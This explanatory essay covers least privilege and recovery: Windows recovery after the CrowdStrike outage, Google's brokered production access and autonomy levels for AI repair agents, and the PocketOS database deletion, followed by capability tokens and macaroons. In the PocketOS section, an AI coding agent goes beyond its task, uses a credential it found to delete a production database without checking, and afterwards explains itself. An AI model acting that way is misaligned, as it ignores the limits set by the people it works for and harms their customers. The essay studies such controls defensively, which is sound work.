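The repairs also took a lot of work. If each of the 8.5 million computers had taken a technician 15 minutes, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. CrowdStrike found that by 29 July, the number of Windows computers connecting to its service was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That count includes computers that never crashed, so it doesn't show how many of the 8.5 million still needed repair.

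### Quick machine recovery

The outage led Microsoft to start the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to make such failures rarer and easier to fix. One result is quick machine recovery. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it can open a small separate recovery system, connect to the internet and download a fix from Microsoft. In July 2024 such a fix might have deleted the faulty file without a technician or an administrator's password.

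The same route lets Microsoft change files remotely on computers whose security software isn't running, which is dangerous if a fix is fake or faulty. Microsoft digitally signs the updates it distributes through Windows Update, which stops an outsider from substituting a different file in transit. Signing doesn't help if an intruder gains access to the system that publishes fixes, or if Microsoft itself signs a faulty fix. The CrowdStrike outage resembled the second case, because Channel File 291 was a faulty file that CrowdStrike itself had released.

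Companies can also limit their own exposure. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* reported that the feature would become generally available in summer 2025 "with full control for IT administrators". An administrator who distrusts remote repair can therefore keep the feature switched off, but would then have to visit machines in person in the next outage. Where the feature is left on, its safety still depends mostly on Microsoft.

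Quick machine recovery acts only when a computer can't start, just as the relays disconnect customers only when the grid's frequency falls. This restriction is probably its best protection. An attacker would have to make computers fail as well as control the fix, and a mistaken fix would reach only machines that were already out of service. Such a fix could still erase their data or weaken their security.

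Disk encryption complicates recovery. A recovery system that changes files on an encrypted disk without anyone typing the key must have another way to unlock the disk, which a thief with a stolen laptop could try to exploit.

### A platform outside the kernel

Another part of the initiative, the Windows endpoint security platform, is meant to prevent this kind of crash by letting security products monitor and block activity from user mode, where they have less privilege. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) reported that a private preview would begin in July 2025 for eight security companies, including CrowdStrike and Sophos. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*.

 

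The monitoring and blocking still happen in the kernel, but Microsoft's code does them. In *WESP*, DbgMan (2026) reverse-engineered the new driver and found that it handles 45 types of event. A security product sends the driver rules, such as one that blocks a certain program from starting, and receives notifications from it. The driver also checks which products may connect. This design closely resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's protected subsystem, which outside programs can call only at fixed entry points.

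If a product in user mode makes an error like Falcon's, the product crashes and the computer keeps running, though perhaps without protection. But kernel code still receives the rules, as it did channel files. A rule that Microsoft's driver handled badly could crash computers whichever company's product they used. Microsoft wrote the driver in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent reads beyond the end of a list, but a driver that halts on such an error can still crash the computer. Microsoft says that Windows can recover if a product or rule causes a problem during startup.

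Adoption had barely begun in early December 2026. Microsoft's schedule lists Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint for the end of 2026, and six other products, including Falcon and a preview version of Defender, for the first half of 2027. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the move as partial. CrowdStrike's technology chief said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already provides, which suggests Falcon will keep its driver.

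### What still needs a driver

After a Microsoft summit in September 2024, Watkiss listed eight functions that Windows could offer to reduce the need for drivers. According to Microsoft's announcement, the first release covers files, processes, the registry (Windows's database of settings) and Object Manager, which tracks the resources that programs use.

| Function on Sophos's list | Named in Microsoft's announcement |
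|---|---|
| Allow or block access to files | Yes |
| Allow or block access to the registry | Yes |
| Monitor and control running programs | Yes |
| Inspect, block or redirect network traffic | No |
| Block unauthorised kernel drivers | No |
| Keep tamper-proof records about files and programs | No |
| Place monitoring code inside other programs | No |
| Protect the security product from removal | No |

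Microsoft gives its four areas as examples, so the platform may do more than the table shows. But DbgMan's list of event types also leaves out network traffic, which two of Sophos's five drivers handle. Sophos has another driver because Windows required one before a security program could have protected status. DbgMan found that the new platform checks for this status, so products may have to keep at least that small driver.

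The lack of protection against other drivers is a serious objection to moving security products out of the kernel, because a product outside the kernel has less privilege than an attacker who gets a malicious driver into it. Watkiss wants products to be able to block such drivers, and wants Windows to stop even administrators from overriding a product's decisions.

Stronger protection against tampering would make some repairs harder. In July 2024, technicians fixed computers by deleting part of a security product without using the product itself. Attackers would like to do the same, and perfect protection against tampering would have blocked both groups. Watkiss accepts that there should be some other way to remove a product if necessary, but whoever controls that method can disable the computer's defences.

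Apple has gone further than Microsoft. It introduced security interfaces for macOS a year before making them compulsory, and its next major release removed kernel access for all vendors. Linux has eBPF, which checks small programs before loading them into the kernel. The check is too strict to allow text pattern matching, the kind of work that Falcon's faulty component did. Watkiss thinks such limits would make eBPF a poor basis for blocking attacks on Windows, though it could still collect information.

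Competition is another concern, because Microsoft sells Defender and also controls what its rivals can observe through the platform. A reseller told CRN that strong enough Microsoft tools could reduce the need for other companies' products. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, a Microsoft representative answered such concerns by saying "I feel very agnostic" and called a choice of vendors the secret of Windows's success. According to Cimpanu, Microsoft involved the vendors in the design to avoid accusations of favouring Defender. A better test of Microsoft's neutrality will be whether it gives up Defender's kernel access when its rivals give up theirs.

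### Less privilege with the same power to block

The platform is evidence that permissions sufficient for a repair are not always sufficient for serious harm. Stopping a malicious program never required the ability to crash the kernel. Security companies had both abilities because Windows offered no adequate way to get the first without the second. Microsoft has now separated them for files, processes and the registry.

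The power to block programs is still dangerous. A rule that stops malware from starting can also stop the program that employees use to log in, which leaves the computer about as useless as if it had crashed. No interface can remove this danger entirely, because the security product can misjudge a program. But the redesign makes the mistake easier to correct, because a computer that is still running can receive a new rule over the network, unless the bad rule has blocked the program that fetches new rules.

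## Google's brokered access to production systems

Google's engineers do much of their maintenance without direct access to the company's servers. An engineer who wants to stop a program sends the command to a credential broker, which Google calls a safe proxy. The broker checks the command and runs it.

### Why Google took away direct access

Google's site reliability engineers (SREs) look after production, the live systems that serve users. They used to do this through SSH, a program that opens a command line on another machine. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024), someone with that access could change how a running program behaves or steal credentials, and auditors would struggle to reconstruct what had happened. Honest engineers can also cause outages by mistake. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) gives the example of an engineer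 who means to shut down a service in a location without users but mistypes the location's name.

The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that 14 engineers share the on-call duty for each service, so 100 services need 1,400 engineers. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.999^14, or about 1.4%, for a single team. For all 1,400 engineers, it is 1 − 0.999^1,400, or about 75%. If each engineer's chance were halved, the overall chance would still be about 50%.

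Google responded with Zero Touch Prod, a project that allows changes to production only if automation makes them, software checks them beforehand, or an engineer makes them through an audited break-glass route in an emergency. Safe proxies are among the tools that enforce this rule.

### One command through the proxy

Suppose an engineer needs to stop a job on Borg, the system that assigns programs to Google's servers. In a case study, Google describes how its Tool Proxy, which runs command-line tools, handles the request:

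1. The engineer types the usual command with a prefix that sends it to the proxy.
2. The proxy consults its policy and confirms that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
3. Because the policy requires approval for this tool, the proxy waits until someone in a group of lead administrators agrees.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the output, including any error, to the engineer.

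The proxy logs the request and every check. The servers accept direct connections only in emergencies, so the engineer can't bypass the proxy by leaving out the prefix. Policies can let harmless commands, such as listing how much computing capacity programs use, run without approval.

The sample policy in the case study lets the engineer run the Borg tool with any parameters once a lead administrator agrees, so only the approver can stop a disastrous command. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, recommends asking people to approve narrow operations, because the approver can then see exactly what will happen. Someone who approves a colleague's membership in a powerful group can't know what the colleague will do with it. The paper also warns that engineers may not feel able to refuse a request from a manager.

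A second approval protects against a stolen account only if the intruder can't also take over the approver's account, as the Stryker attack showed. Barrett and colleagues consider large companies particularly vulnerable because everyone uses the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requester also confirm the command on a secured phone. This protects against compromised computers, but a malicious employee would simply confirm the command, so they recommend requiring a colleague's approval as well.

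### What an intruder gains by capturing a broker

Some brokers hold a powerful credential, such as an administrator's password, and use it for every request they accept. Every request then reaches the target system under the same administrator account, so that system can't distinguish permitted requests from forbidden ones. An intruder who takes over the broker can copy the password and bypass the broker's checks. The copied password keeps working after the broker is shut down, until someone changes it.

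Google's safe proxies pass on the caller's identity, and the target system has its own list of the operations each kind of caller may perform. Google points out that no request runs under the proxy's own role, so taking over the proxy does not in itself give an intruder high privileges. The intruder would have to misuse the privileges of the proxy's callers.

The protection this gives depends on how the target confirms the caller's identity. If the target accepts any name the proxy supplies, an intruder who controls the proxy can impersonate every engineer and gain all their permissions. If each engineer signs the exact command with a key that the proxy doesn't have, the intruder can block commands and read their results but can't issue new ones. Suppose a proxy serves 1,000 servers, and an intruder controls it for an hour in which engineers send signed commands to 20 of them. The intruder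 can interfere with work on those 20, but could have attacked all 1,000 if the proxy had stored an administrator's password.

Google's SSH proxies are probably a more valuable target. Some teams can't predict which commands they will need, so a program on their machines accepts arbitrary commands, but only from a proxy run by a security team. According to Google Cloud, this proxy decides whether to authorise each command. An intruder who controlled the proxy could probably bypass this check and run any command on the machines that trust it. Google has in effect moved the risk from many engineers' accounts to a few proxies that specialists can guard closely.

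### How many outages the controls could prevent

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka explain that Google set criteria for classifying outages, applied them to a sample of post-mortems (reports engineers write after an outage) and extrapolated the result to all post-mortems. Their slides give neither the criteria nor the sample size. The figure also depends on staff judging what would have happened under different rules. Google concluded that the savings would significantly exceed the cost of adopting the project.

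Zero Touch Prod would not have helped with the other 87% of outages, and engineers would have had to repair them under its restrictions. If outages last an hour on average and the project completely prevents 13 in every 100, it saves 780 minutes. Delaying the repair of each of the other 87 by nine minutes would cancel the saving. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, two Google SREs, Beekley and Bird (2022), put the time to get a colleague's approval and reroute traffic at about a minute, so most of the saving would probably remain. The 13% estimate probably also misses much of the protection against sabotage, because a sample of past outages contains only the sabotage that someone attempted.

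Automation can cause outages too. *CAPA*, by Liu, Scott and colleagues, reports that at least 58% of outages since 2018 in Google's cluster networks, which connect the servers in its data centres, resulted from management operations such as upgrades, repairs and changes to settings. Many of the operations that caused these outages were automatic, and a faulty program can repeat one mistake in every data centre much faster than a person could. The 58% is not directly comparable with the 13%, which comes from a different set of outages and counts only those that Zero Touch Prod would have helped with.

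Google therefore put proxies between its automation and its networks as well. Before changing most equipment, a program has to drain it by moving its traffic elsewhere. The proxy rejects the request if the remaining equipment couldn't carry the traffic or if too many other networks are changing at once. In one incident, a bug altered the planned design of every cluster network, and automated systems began a huge number of changes to match the new plan. The proxies let only a few through, and draining kept those few from disrupting traffic.

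Liu and colleagues report that serious incidents caused by management operations fell by 73% between 2018 and 2022, adjusted for the growth of the network. They attribute most of this to the new controls, though they acknowledge that the figures don't prove it. They also reviewed past outages of this kind and judged that the controls could have prevented or reduced 84% of them. The controls could not help when staff unplugged cables that were still carrying traffic, because a proxy can't block a physical action.

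### AI agents and the actuation layer

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google applies much the same approach to AI agents that repair production systems. Google released the paper on 28 May 2026, according to the blog post *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint*. Each agent has its own identity, separate from any person's, and receives access only when it needs it. An agent that borrowed its developer's standing access could do everything the developer could, and its actions would appear in the logs as the developer's. Separate identities also let Google reserve some operations for people.

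Google grades agents by how much they may do without a person. At every level, software already monitors the systems for problems.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves a repair | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A person | A person | A person |
| L1 | Software | A person | A person |
| L2 | Software | A person | Software |
| L3 | Software | Software, in specific situations | Software |
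| L4 | Software | Software, even in unfamiliar situations | Software |

Google's main repair agent, AI Operator, responds first when an alert arrives. It investigates several possible causes at once, chooses a repair and waits to see whether the alert clears. If the alert persists, it investigates again. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, and passes an incident to a person if it can't find the cause. It has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how often its repairs worked. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the head of Google's SRE teams is more cautious, saying that for now the company wants a person involved in any repair that changes production.

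AI Operator can't carry out a repair directly, so it sends its proposal to a separate actuation layer, which Google calls Actus or the Actuation Agent. This layer gives the agent a list of available repairs, such as moving traffic or adding capacity, and turns its choice into an exact plan. The layer then performs a dry run, which predicts the plan's effects without changing anything. It also confirms that the plan concerns an open incident and checks for other actions under way. If the risk is high or production is behaving abnormally, the layer lowers an L3 request to L2, which requires a person to approve the plan. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent's actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

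The open-incident check makes permission depend on the state of the system, as the frequency relays in Spain's grid do. It should stop an agent from mistakenly "repairing" a healthy service, but anyone who can open an incident can satisfy it. Google also lowers the agent's autonomy when production is abnormal, so the agent has to wait for a person during the worst outages, when speed matters most. Google might accept this delay because of cases like the Iberian blackout, where the relays followed their rule in a situation their designers had not foreseen.

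Permission to press the Red Button is safer to grant than permission to make repairs. An intruder who pressed the button could stop AI repairs during an outage, but engineers could still make the repairs themselves.

### Tools that can't take down production

Papapanagiotou and colleagues also require that no tool be able to take down production by itself, whether an agent or a person is using it. For instance, if an agent requests to drain a location, the actuation layer first checks that the other locations have enough spare capacity.

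Suppose a service runs in four locations. Each can handle 100 units of traffic and receives 70 during the day. Draining one location leaves a capacity of 300 for 280 units, so the tool allows it. Draining a second would leave only 200, so the tool blocks it. At night, when each location receives 40 units, the tool can safely drain two. Because the tool blocks any drain that would overload the service, it doesn't have to determine whether the request comes from a careful engineer, an intruder or a confused agent.

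This is a stronger protection than approval, since two people can agree to a mistake, but tools that are safe individually may not be safe together. Liu and colleagues found that most of the outages they studied happened despite some limit on the rate of changes. In some, a series of permitted operations gradually weakened the network until it failed. Their proxies now use a shared measure of remaining capacity, which falls when any program drains equipment or when hardware breaks. Once it reaches the minimum, further drains have to wait.

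A safety rule can also obstruct a repair. In one outage, a faulty rollout of new settings left many network switches unhealthy, and engineers needed to restart them. They would normally have drained each switch of traffic first, but the routing software had stopped accepting changes because so many switches were unresponsive. The engineers had to find an emergency override to restart the switches without draining them.

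### Diagnosis without write access

Engineers spend much of an outage finding out what is wrong, which mostly requires permission to read. One of Google's AI systems gives the on-call engineer a likely cause and suggests how to check it, but changes nothing in production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that this information alone cut the average time to mitigation, the time until users are no longer affected, by 10%. The figure comes from A/B tests comparing incidents with and without the AI's help.

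Google's investigation dashboards, which gather evidence about an incident and run automatic checks, cut mitigation time by about 44% for the incidents they support. An outage that would have taken an hour to mitigate would take about 34 minutes with a dashboard, compared with 54 minutes if the engineer had only the suggested cause. The 44% probably overstates the benefit of reading the evidence alone, because the dashboards also let engineers start some repairs directly and may support the kinds of incident that are easiest to diagnose.

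Meta's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026) reports a larger effect. It says an investigation agent that had handled more than 1,000 incidents in the company's recommendation systems cut the time from detection to mitigation by 60% and matched senior engineers about 80% of the time. If the agent is wrong in many of the other cases, it could send people after the wrong cause, as Knight's staff went after the wrong software. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about using AI in outages, Anthropic engineer Palcuie (2026) describes AI as extremely good at reading logs but still weak at telling causes from coincidences.

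These results suggest that an organisation can get much of an AI agent's value in repairs while giving it little or no permission to change anything. Diagnosis also reduces the permissions the repair needs, because an engineer who knows the cause can request a specific operation on a specific target, which an approver can judge much more easily.

Read access is also risky, because logs and databases may contain customers' data or passwords. Barrett and colleagues rate permission to read highly sensitive data as high risk, the same as permission to change it. Diagnosing an outage also doesn't end it, so somebody still needs permission to make the repair.

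### Faults outside the list of repairs

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated incident in which Google's AI model, Gemini, chooses from a fixed set of standard repairs, including moving traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. Gemini recommends a restart, and the engineer approves it, but it doesn't work. Gemini then finds an error in a recent change to the service's settings and writes code that reverses the change and adds a safeguard. The engineer has to review and approve the code before an automated system installs it.

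A code change can alter almost anything about a program, so it can make this fix even if nobody put the fix on a list of permitted repairs in advance, but it can also do almost any kind of harm. Google relies on review and gradual rollout to catch bad changes, and both take time. The delay may be acceptable if another repair has already eased the problem for users, but in the simulated incident nothing had.

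Rolling back, one of the most useful repairs listed, may also become less reliable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to increase the amount of new code at least fourfold. If dozens of changes have followed the faulty one, returning to the last good version may remove security fixes made since then. The researchers recommend using AI systems to write corrections quickly and adding switches that turn off individual features.

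When an engineer needs a command that no existing tool covers, a colleague can approve that exact command for a single use. Beekley and Bird's team requires its members to try automation first, then a guided tool, and only then an approved command. After the team began enforcing this order in 2022, its use of approved commands fell by half from the previous year. The team still files a request for automation whenever it has to work by hand, but it doesn't always build the automation. For example, one set of credentials needs a manual procedure that takes a couple of hours a year, which is less work than replacing it.

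### When the broker fails

A proxy can fail during the outage that engineers need it to repair. Google usually runs the Tool Proxy as a Borg job, so a serious fault in Borg could also disable a tool for repairing Borg. Running several copies of the proxy helps if one crashes, but not if they all depend on the same broken system.

A Google outage in June 2019 had some of these features. According to Google Cloud, a change meant for a few servers in one region reached many more across several regions, and those regions stopped using over half of their network capacity. The resulting congestion also disrupted the tools engineers were using to investigate. They halted the faulty automation, but this did not restore the network, much as disconnecting Knight would not have removed its unwanted shares. Google Cloud reports that the network's control software had lost its settings in several locations,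 so staff had to rebuild and redistribute them.

Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when a maintenance command disconnected all its data centres. A checking system should have stopped the command, but it had a bug. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's login system. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, says the outage lasted about six hours.

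Beekley and Bird's team allows break-glass access only if an incident needs an immediate change, the normal tools can't make that change, the approval system is unavailable, and the person should have access to the affected system. If the proxy is down, Czapiński and Wolafka have engineers request temporary membership of the groups that control production, which restores the direct access that the proxy replaced.

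An intruder might therefore try to disable the proxy to obtain break-glass access. With an engineer's stolen account, the intruder could cite the real outage to make a convincing request. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting some break-glass access to a few physically secured rooms, which would keep out an intruder who has only stolen credentials. They also recommend monitoring every use and testing the access regularly. Liu and colleagues add that Google's emergency network tools are more likely to contain undiscovered bugs because people seldom use them.

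Logs may not show what someone did with break-glass access. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many systems that record command-line sessions. They suggest that teams review each emergency use together, because teammates are the most likely to notice a suspicious one. If the same task keeps requiring break-glass access, the team can build a narrow tool for it.

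Google requires a colleague's approval even for emergency access to its most critical services, except when its staff would otherwise be locked out. For that case it keeps SSH keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and one person can use them alone. In *AI in SRE*, Google's companion post to the paper on AI agents, Malesevic and Heiser similarly require plans for keeping services running when the AI fails. Destroying the offline keys would prevent their misuse, but a failure of the approval system might then leave no one able to repair it.

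## The PocketOS deletion and capability tokens

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the whole database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent used a credential it had found in an ordinary file. PocketOS had stored the credential there without knowing what it could do. Google, by contrast, keeps its most powerful emergency keys offline on special hardware.

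### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS ran its software on Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway keeps customers' data in volumes, which work like hard disks attached to the customers' programs. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, a credential that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove PocketOS's web domains. The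 agent used it to send a single volumeDelete command with the ID of the volume that held the production database. Railway deleted the volume and its attached backups without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not match what led it to act.

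Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch, the nine seconds, the token's original purpose and the agent's explanation.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

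### What Railway recovered and changed

Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told ABC News the restoration took 30 minutes once his team had connected with Crane.

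Abdelwahab describes two kinds of backup: those that customers schedule, and "disaster backups" that Railway keeps off site for every customer in case a data centre fails. He doesn't say which kind Railway used to restore PocketOS's data. The off-site copies seem most likely, but he also says that the deletion made backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, so some of PocketOS's scheduled backups may have survived too.

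Before the incident, Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if a customer deleted it through the dashboard, but erased it immediately if the command came through the API. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. It also delayed the deletion of the attached backups.

The missing delay had already hurt another customer. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that a database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. Deleting one was a reasonable repair, but the customer deleted the one with the production data, using the same API command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. This mistake happened without a stray token or an agent exceeding its task. Railway could not simply remove the command, because deleting a volume is sometimes the right corrective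 action.

### Four separate failures

Four things went wrong at PocketOS, and correcting any one of them would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

| Failure | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| The token allowed more than managing domains | Railway would have refused the deletion |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion within 48 hours |
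| The backups shared the fate of the volume | PocketOS could have restored its latest backup |
| The agent exceeded its task | The agent would not have sent the command |

The agent's behaviour is the hardest of these to control. Crane says both Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. But these rules were only instructions, and Jarmak points out that instructions do not reduce an agent's effective authority.

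Some people blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Crane had not deliberately given the agent permission to delete production data. But the agent could read the file, and the token in the file could be used to delete the data, so the agent's effective authority included the deletion.

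Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, a connection that offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, but overstates its protection by saying an agent therefore can't "go rogue". The agent at PocketOS got around the dashboard's safeguards by sending a command straight to the API, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if it found a powerful token on the same computer.

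### Why the domain token could delete a database

Crane created the token to manage web domains, and it could still have done that if Railway had removed its power to delete storage. The two powers were coupled through bundling, the one source of coupling that is plainly accidental.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the deletion. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab responded that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* lists an account token, which can do anything its owner can do, a workspace token for one workspace, and a project token for one environment within a project. Crane was therefore wrong about environments and resources but right about operations.

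A narrower token might not have saved the database. A project token for staging could not have touched production. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, he would have needed a production token, and even project tokens can delete volumes, as 0xsikipon notes in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*. Only a limit on the token's operations would have let it manage domains without also being able to delete data.

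Railway could add such a limit without redesigning its platform, because its API already has separate commands for different operations. It also checks for permission to delete in some cases. In brezzy1337's *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee explains that an app acting on a user's behalf needs an administrator-level permission to delete a service, while a personal token skips that check. In dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a user asked for a read-only token to give to an AI agent, and the accepted answer was that Railway had none. The answer suggested using the MCP server and instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but such instructions had failed at PocketOS.

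Other hosts divide permissions differently. Akamai's *Delete a volume* describes a permission that applies only to volumes but covers both changing a volume and irreversibly deleting it. The tokens in Baseten's *Create a volume access token* are limited to specified volumes and operations, and they expire.

Narrow tokens can also backfire if they leave out a harmless permission. 0xsikipon complained that a project token can delete a volume but can't rename one. Renaming required a workspace or account token, so people who only wanted to change a name had a reason to use a credential that could delete much more.

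### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A host can't foresee every combination of limits its customers will need, but the holder of a capability token can add limits after the host has issued it. The idea behind these tokens dates from 1966, when computer scientists at MIT were designing systems that many people could use at once. They proposed giving each computation a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read it or write to it. The computation could not use anything that wasn't on its list.

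Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains the advantage with a mistake at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, recorded usage statistics in its own directory. The operating system therefore let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

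Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Capabilities remove the need to switch. The user gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and the capability both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. A user without a capability for the billing file therefore can't direct the compiler's output there.

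The request that deleted PocketOS's database had the same weakness. It identified its target by volume ID, but its authority came from a separate token that covered every volume in the account, so one wrong ID was enough to delete the production volume. If the agent had held only a capability for the staging volume, a wrong ID would have done nothing. The comparison is not exact, because nobody tricked the agent and it picked up the extra authority itself.

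### How a macaroon binds its restrictions

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a capability token for cloud services. The token's holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but can't remove them. The method relies on a message authentication code, or MAC, a short code calculated from a secret key and a piece of text. Anyone with the key can recalculate the code, but without the key it is practically impossible to produce the right code for a new text or to work out the key from a code.

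The service that issues the token has a secret root key, K. It gives the token an identifier, id, and calculates the first signature:

s₀ = MAC(K, id)

Each new restriction, cᵢ, produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sᵢ = MAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest signature. After three restrictions, that signature is

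s₃ = MAC(MAC(MAC(MAC(K, id), c₁), c₂), c₃)

Suppose an engineer holds a token for all of a company's storage and wants an agent to delete a staging volume. At 14:00 the engineer restricts the token to deleting that volume within the next ten minutes. The four-character signatures here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Text in the token | Calculation | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| token 7712 | MAC(K, "token 7712") | 4e91 |
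| volume = staging | MAC(4e91, "volume = staging") | b07c |
| operation = delete | MAC(b07c, "operation = delete") | 29d5 |
| time before 14:10 | MAC(29d5, "time before 14:10") | e83a |

The engineer can do the last three calculations without contacting the service, because each needs only the current signature and the new text. The agent receives the four lines of text and the signature e83a. When the agent sends a request, the service starts from K, repeats the whole chain and compares the result with e83a. It then checks that the request meets every restriction.

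| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the staging volume at 14:05 | Accepted |
| Delete the production volume at 14:05 | Refused, wrong volume |
| Restore the staging volume from a backup at 14:05 | Refused, wrong operation |
| Delete the staging volume at 14:12 | Refused, too late |
| Delete the production volume at 14:05 after cutting "volume = staging" out of the token | Refused, signature doesn't match |
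| Delete the production volume at 14:05 after adding "volume = production" | Refused, no request can meet both volume restrictions |

To remove the volume restriction, the agent would need a valid signature for the shorter list. Calculating that signature requires 4e91, which the engineer kept and the agent can't derive from e83a. An attacker could easily add restrictions but would gain no access by doing so, because every restriction has to hold.

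Birgisson and colleagues' design also allows restrictions that another service must confirm. In their example, a forum lets someone read a stored file only if a separate login service confirms that the reader is "bob". The login service issues its own short-lived macaroon as proof, and the storage service checks it along with the original macaroon. A company could use this for multi-party approval by requiring fresh proof that a second person had agreed to a deletion.

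The cryptography is sound. Birgisson and colleagues report that *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally proved three versions secure. But whoever obtains K can create a token with any restrictions or none. The service also has to be able to interpret and check each restriction.

A macaroon would have helped PocketOS only if Crane had narrowed the token before saving it. The narrowed token would have limited the agent to one volume, but the agent could still have used the original token if it was in a file the agent could read.

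### Restoring the production volume

Deleting a test volume is an easy case for a narrow token, because the token doesn't need to give access to anything valuable. Suppose instead that PocketOS's production database is corrupt and an agent has to restore it from a backup. The engineer can limit the token to the production volume, the restore operation and ten minutes. The agent then can't reach any other volume or delete a backup, but the token still has to let it replace live data, because restoring the database requires that.

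According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can schedule daily backups (kept for 6 days), weekly backups (kept for 27 days) and monthly backups (kept for 89 days). A customer who uses all three schedules has about a dozen backups to choose from. If the corruption began on Tuesday and someone noticed it on Thursday, restoring Wednesday's backup would bring the corruption back. Restoring an older backup than necessary would also lose good data. The oldest backup could be almost three months old, about the age of the one Crane first had to use.

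The engineer can add a fourth restriction that names a single backup. In the earlier model, this cuts the reachable set from about 13 states to two, the current data and the data in that backup. Choosing the wrong one can still do harm. Suppose the database was healthy and the fault was in another program. If customers make ten bookings an hour, restoring a midnight backup at 16:00 removes 160 good bookings. The service can check the volume, operation, backup and time, but it can't check whether the database needed restoring.

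On 15 May Railway listed a new feature, point-in-time recovery for Postgres, a widely used database program. It restores a database to a chosen moment, such as the minute before the corruption began, so a good choice loses far less data. There are also many more wrong moments to choose, since a week contains 10,080 minutes.

Railway could remove the deletion permission from Crane's domain token without affecting any domain, but a restore token can't restore anything unless it can replace live data.

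### Keeping a wrong restore reversible

The remaining danger depends on what happens to the data that the restore replaces. According to Railway's documentation, Railway puts the backup on a new volume, attaches it in place of the old one and keeps the old one in the project. It shows the customer the change for review before applying it. After a wrong restore, the customer can go back to the old volume. Any bookings made in the meantime exist only on the new volume, so somebody has to merge them into the old data, which gets harder the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

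A restore can be undone only while the old volume exists. An agent with a deletion token could make a wrong restore permanent by deleting the unused volume to clean up. With delayed deletion, there are 48 hours to stop this. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

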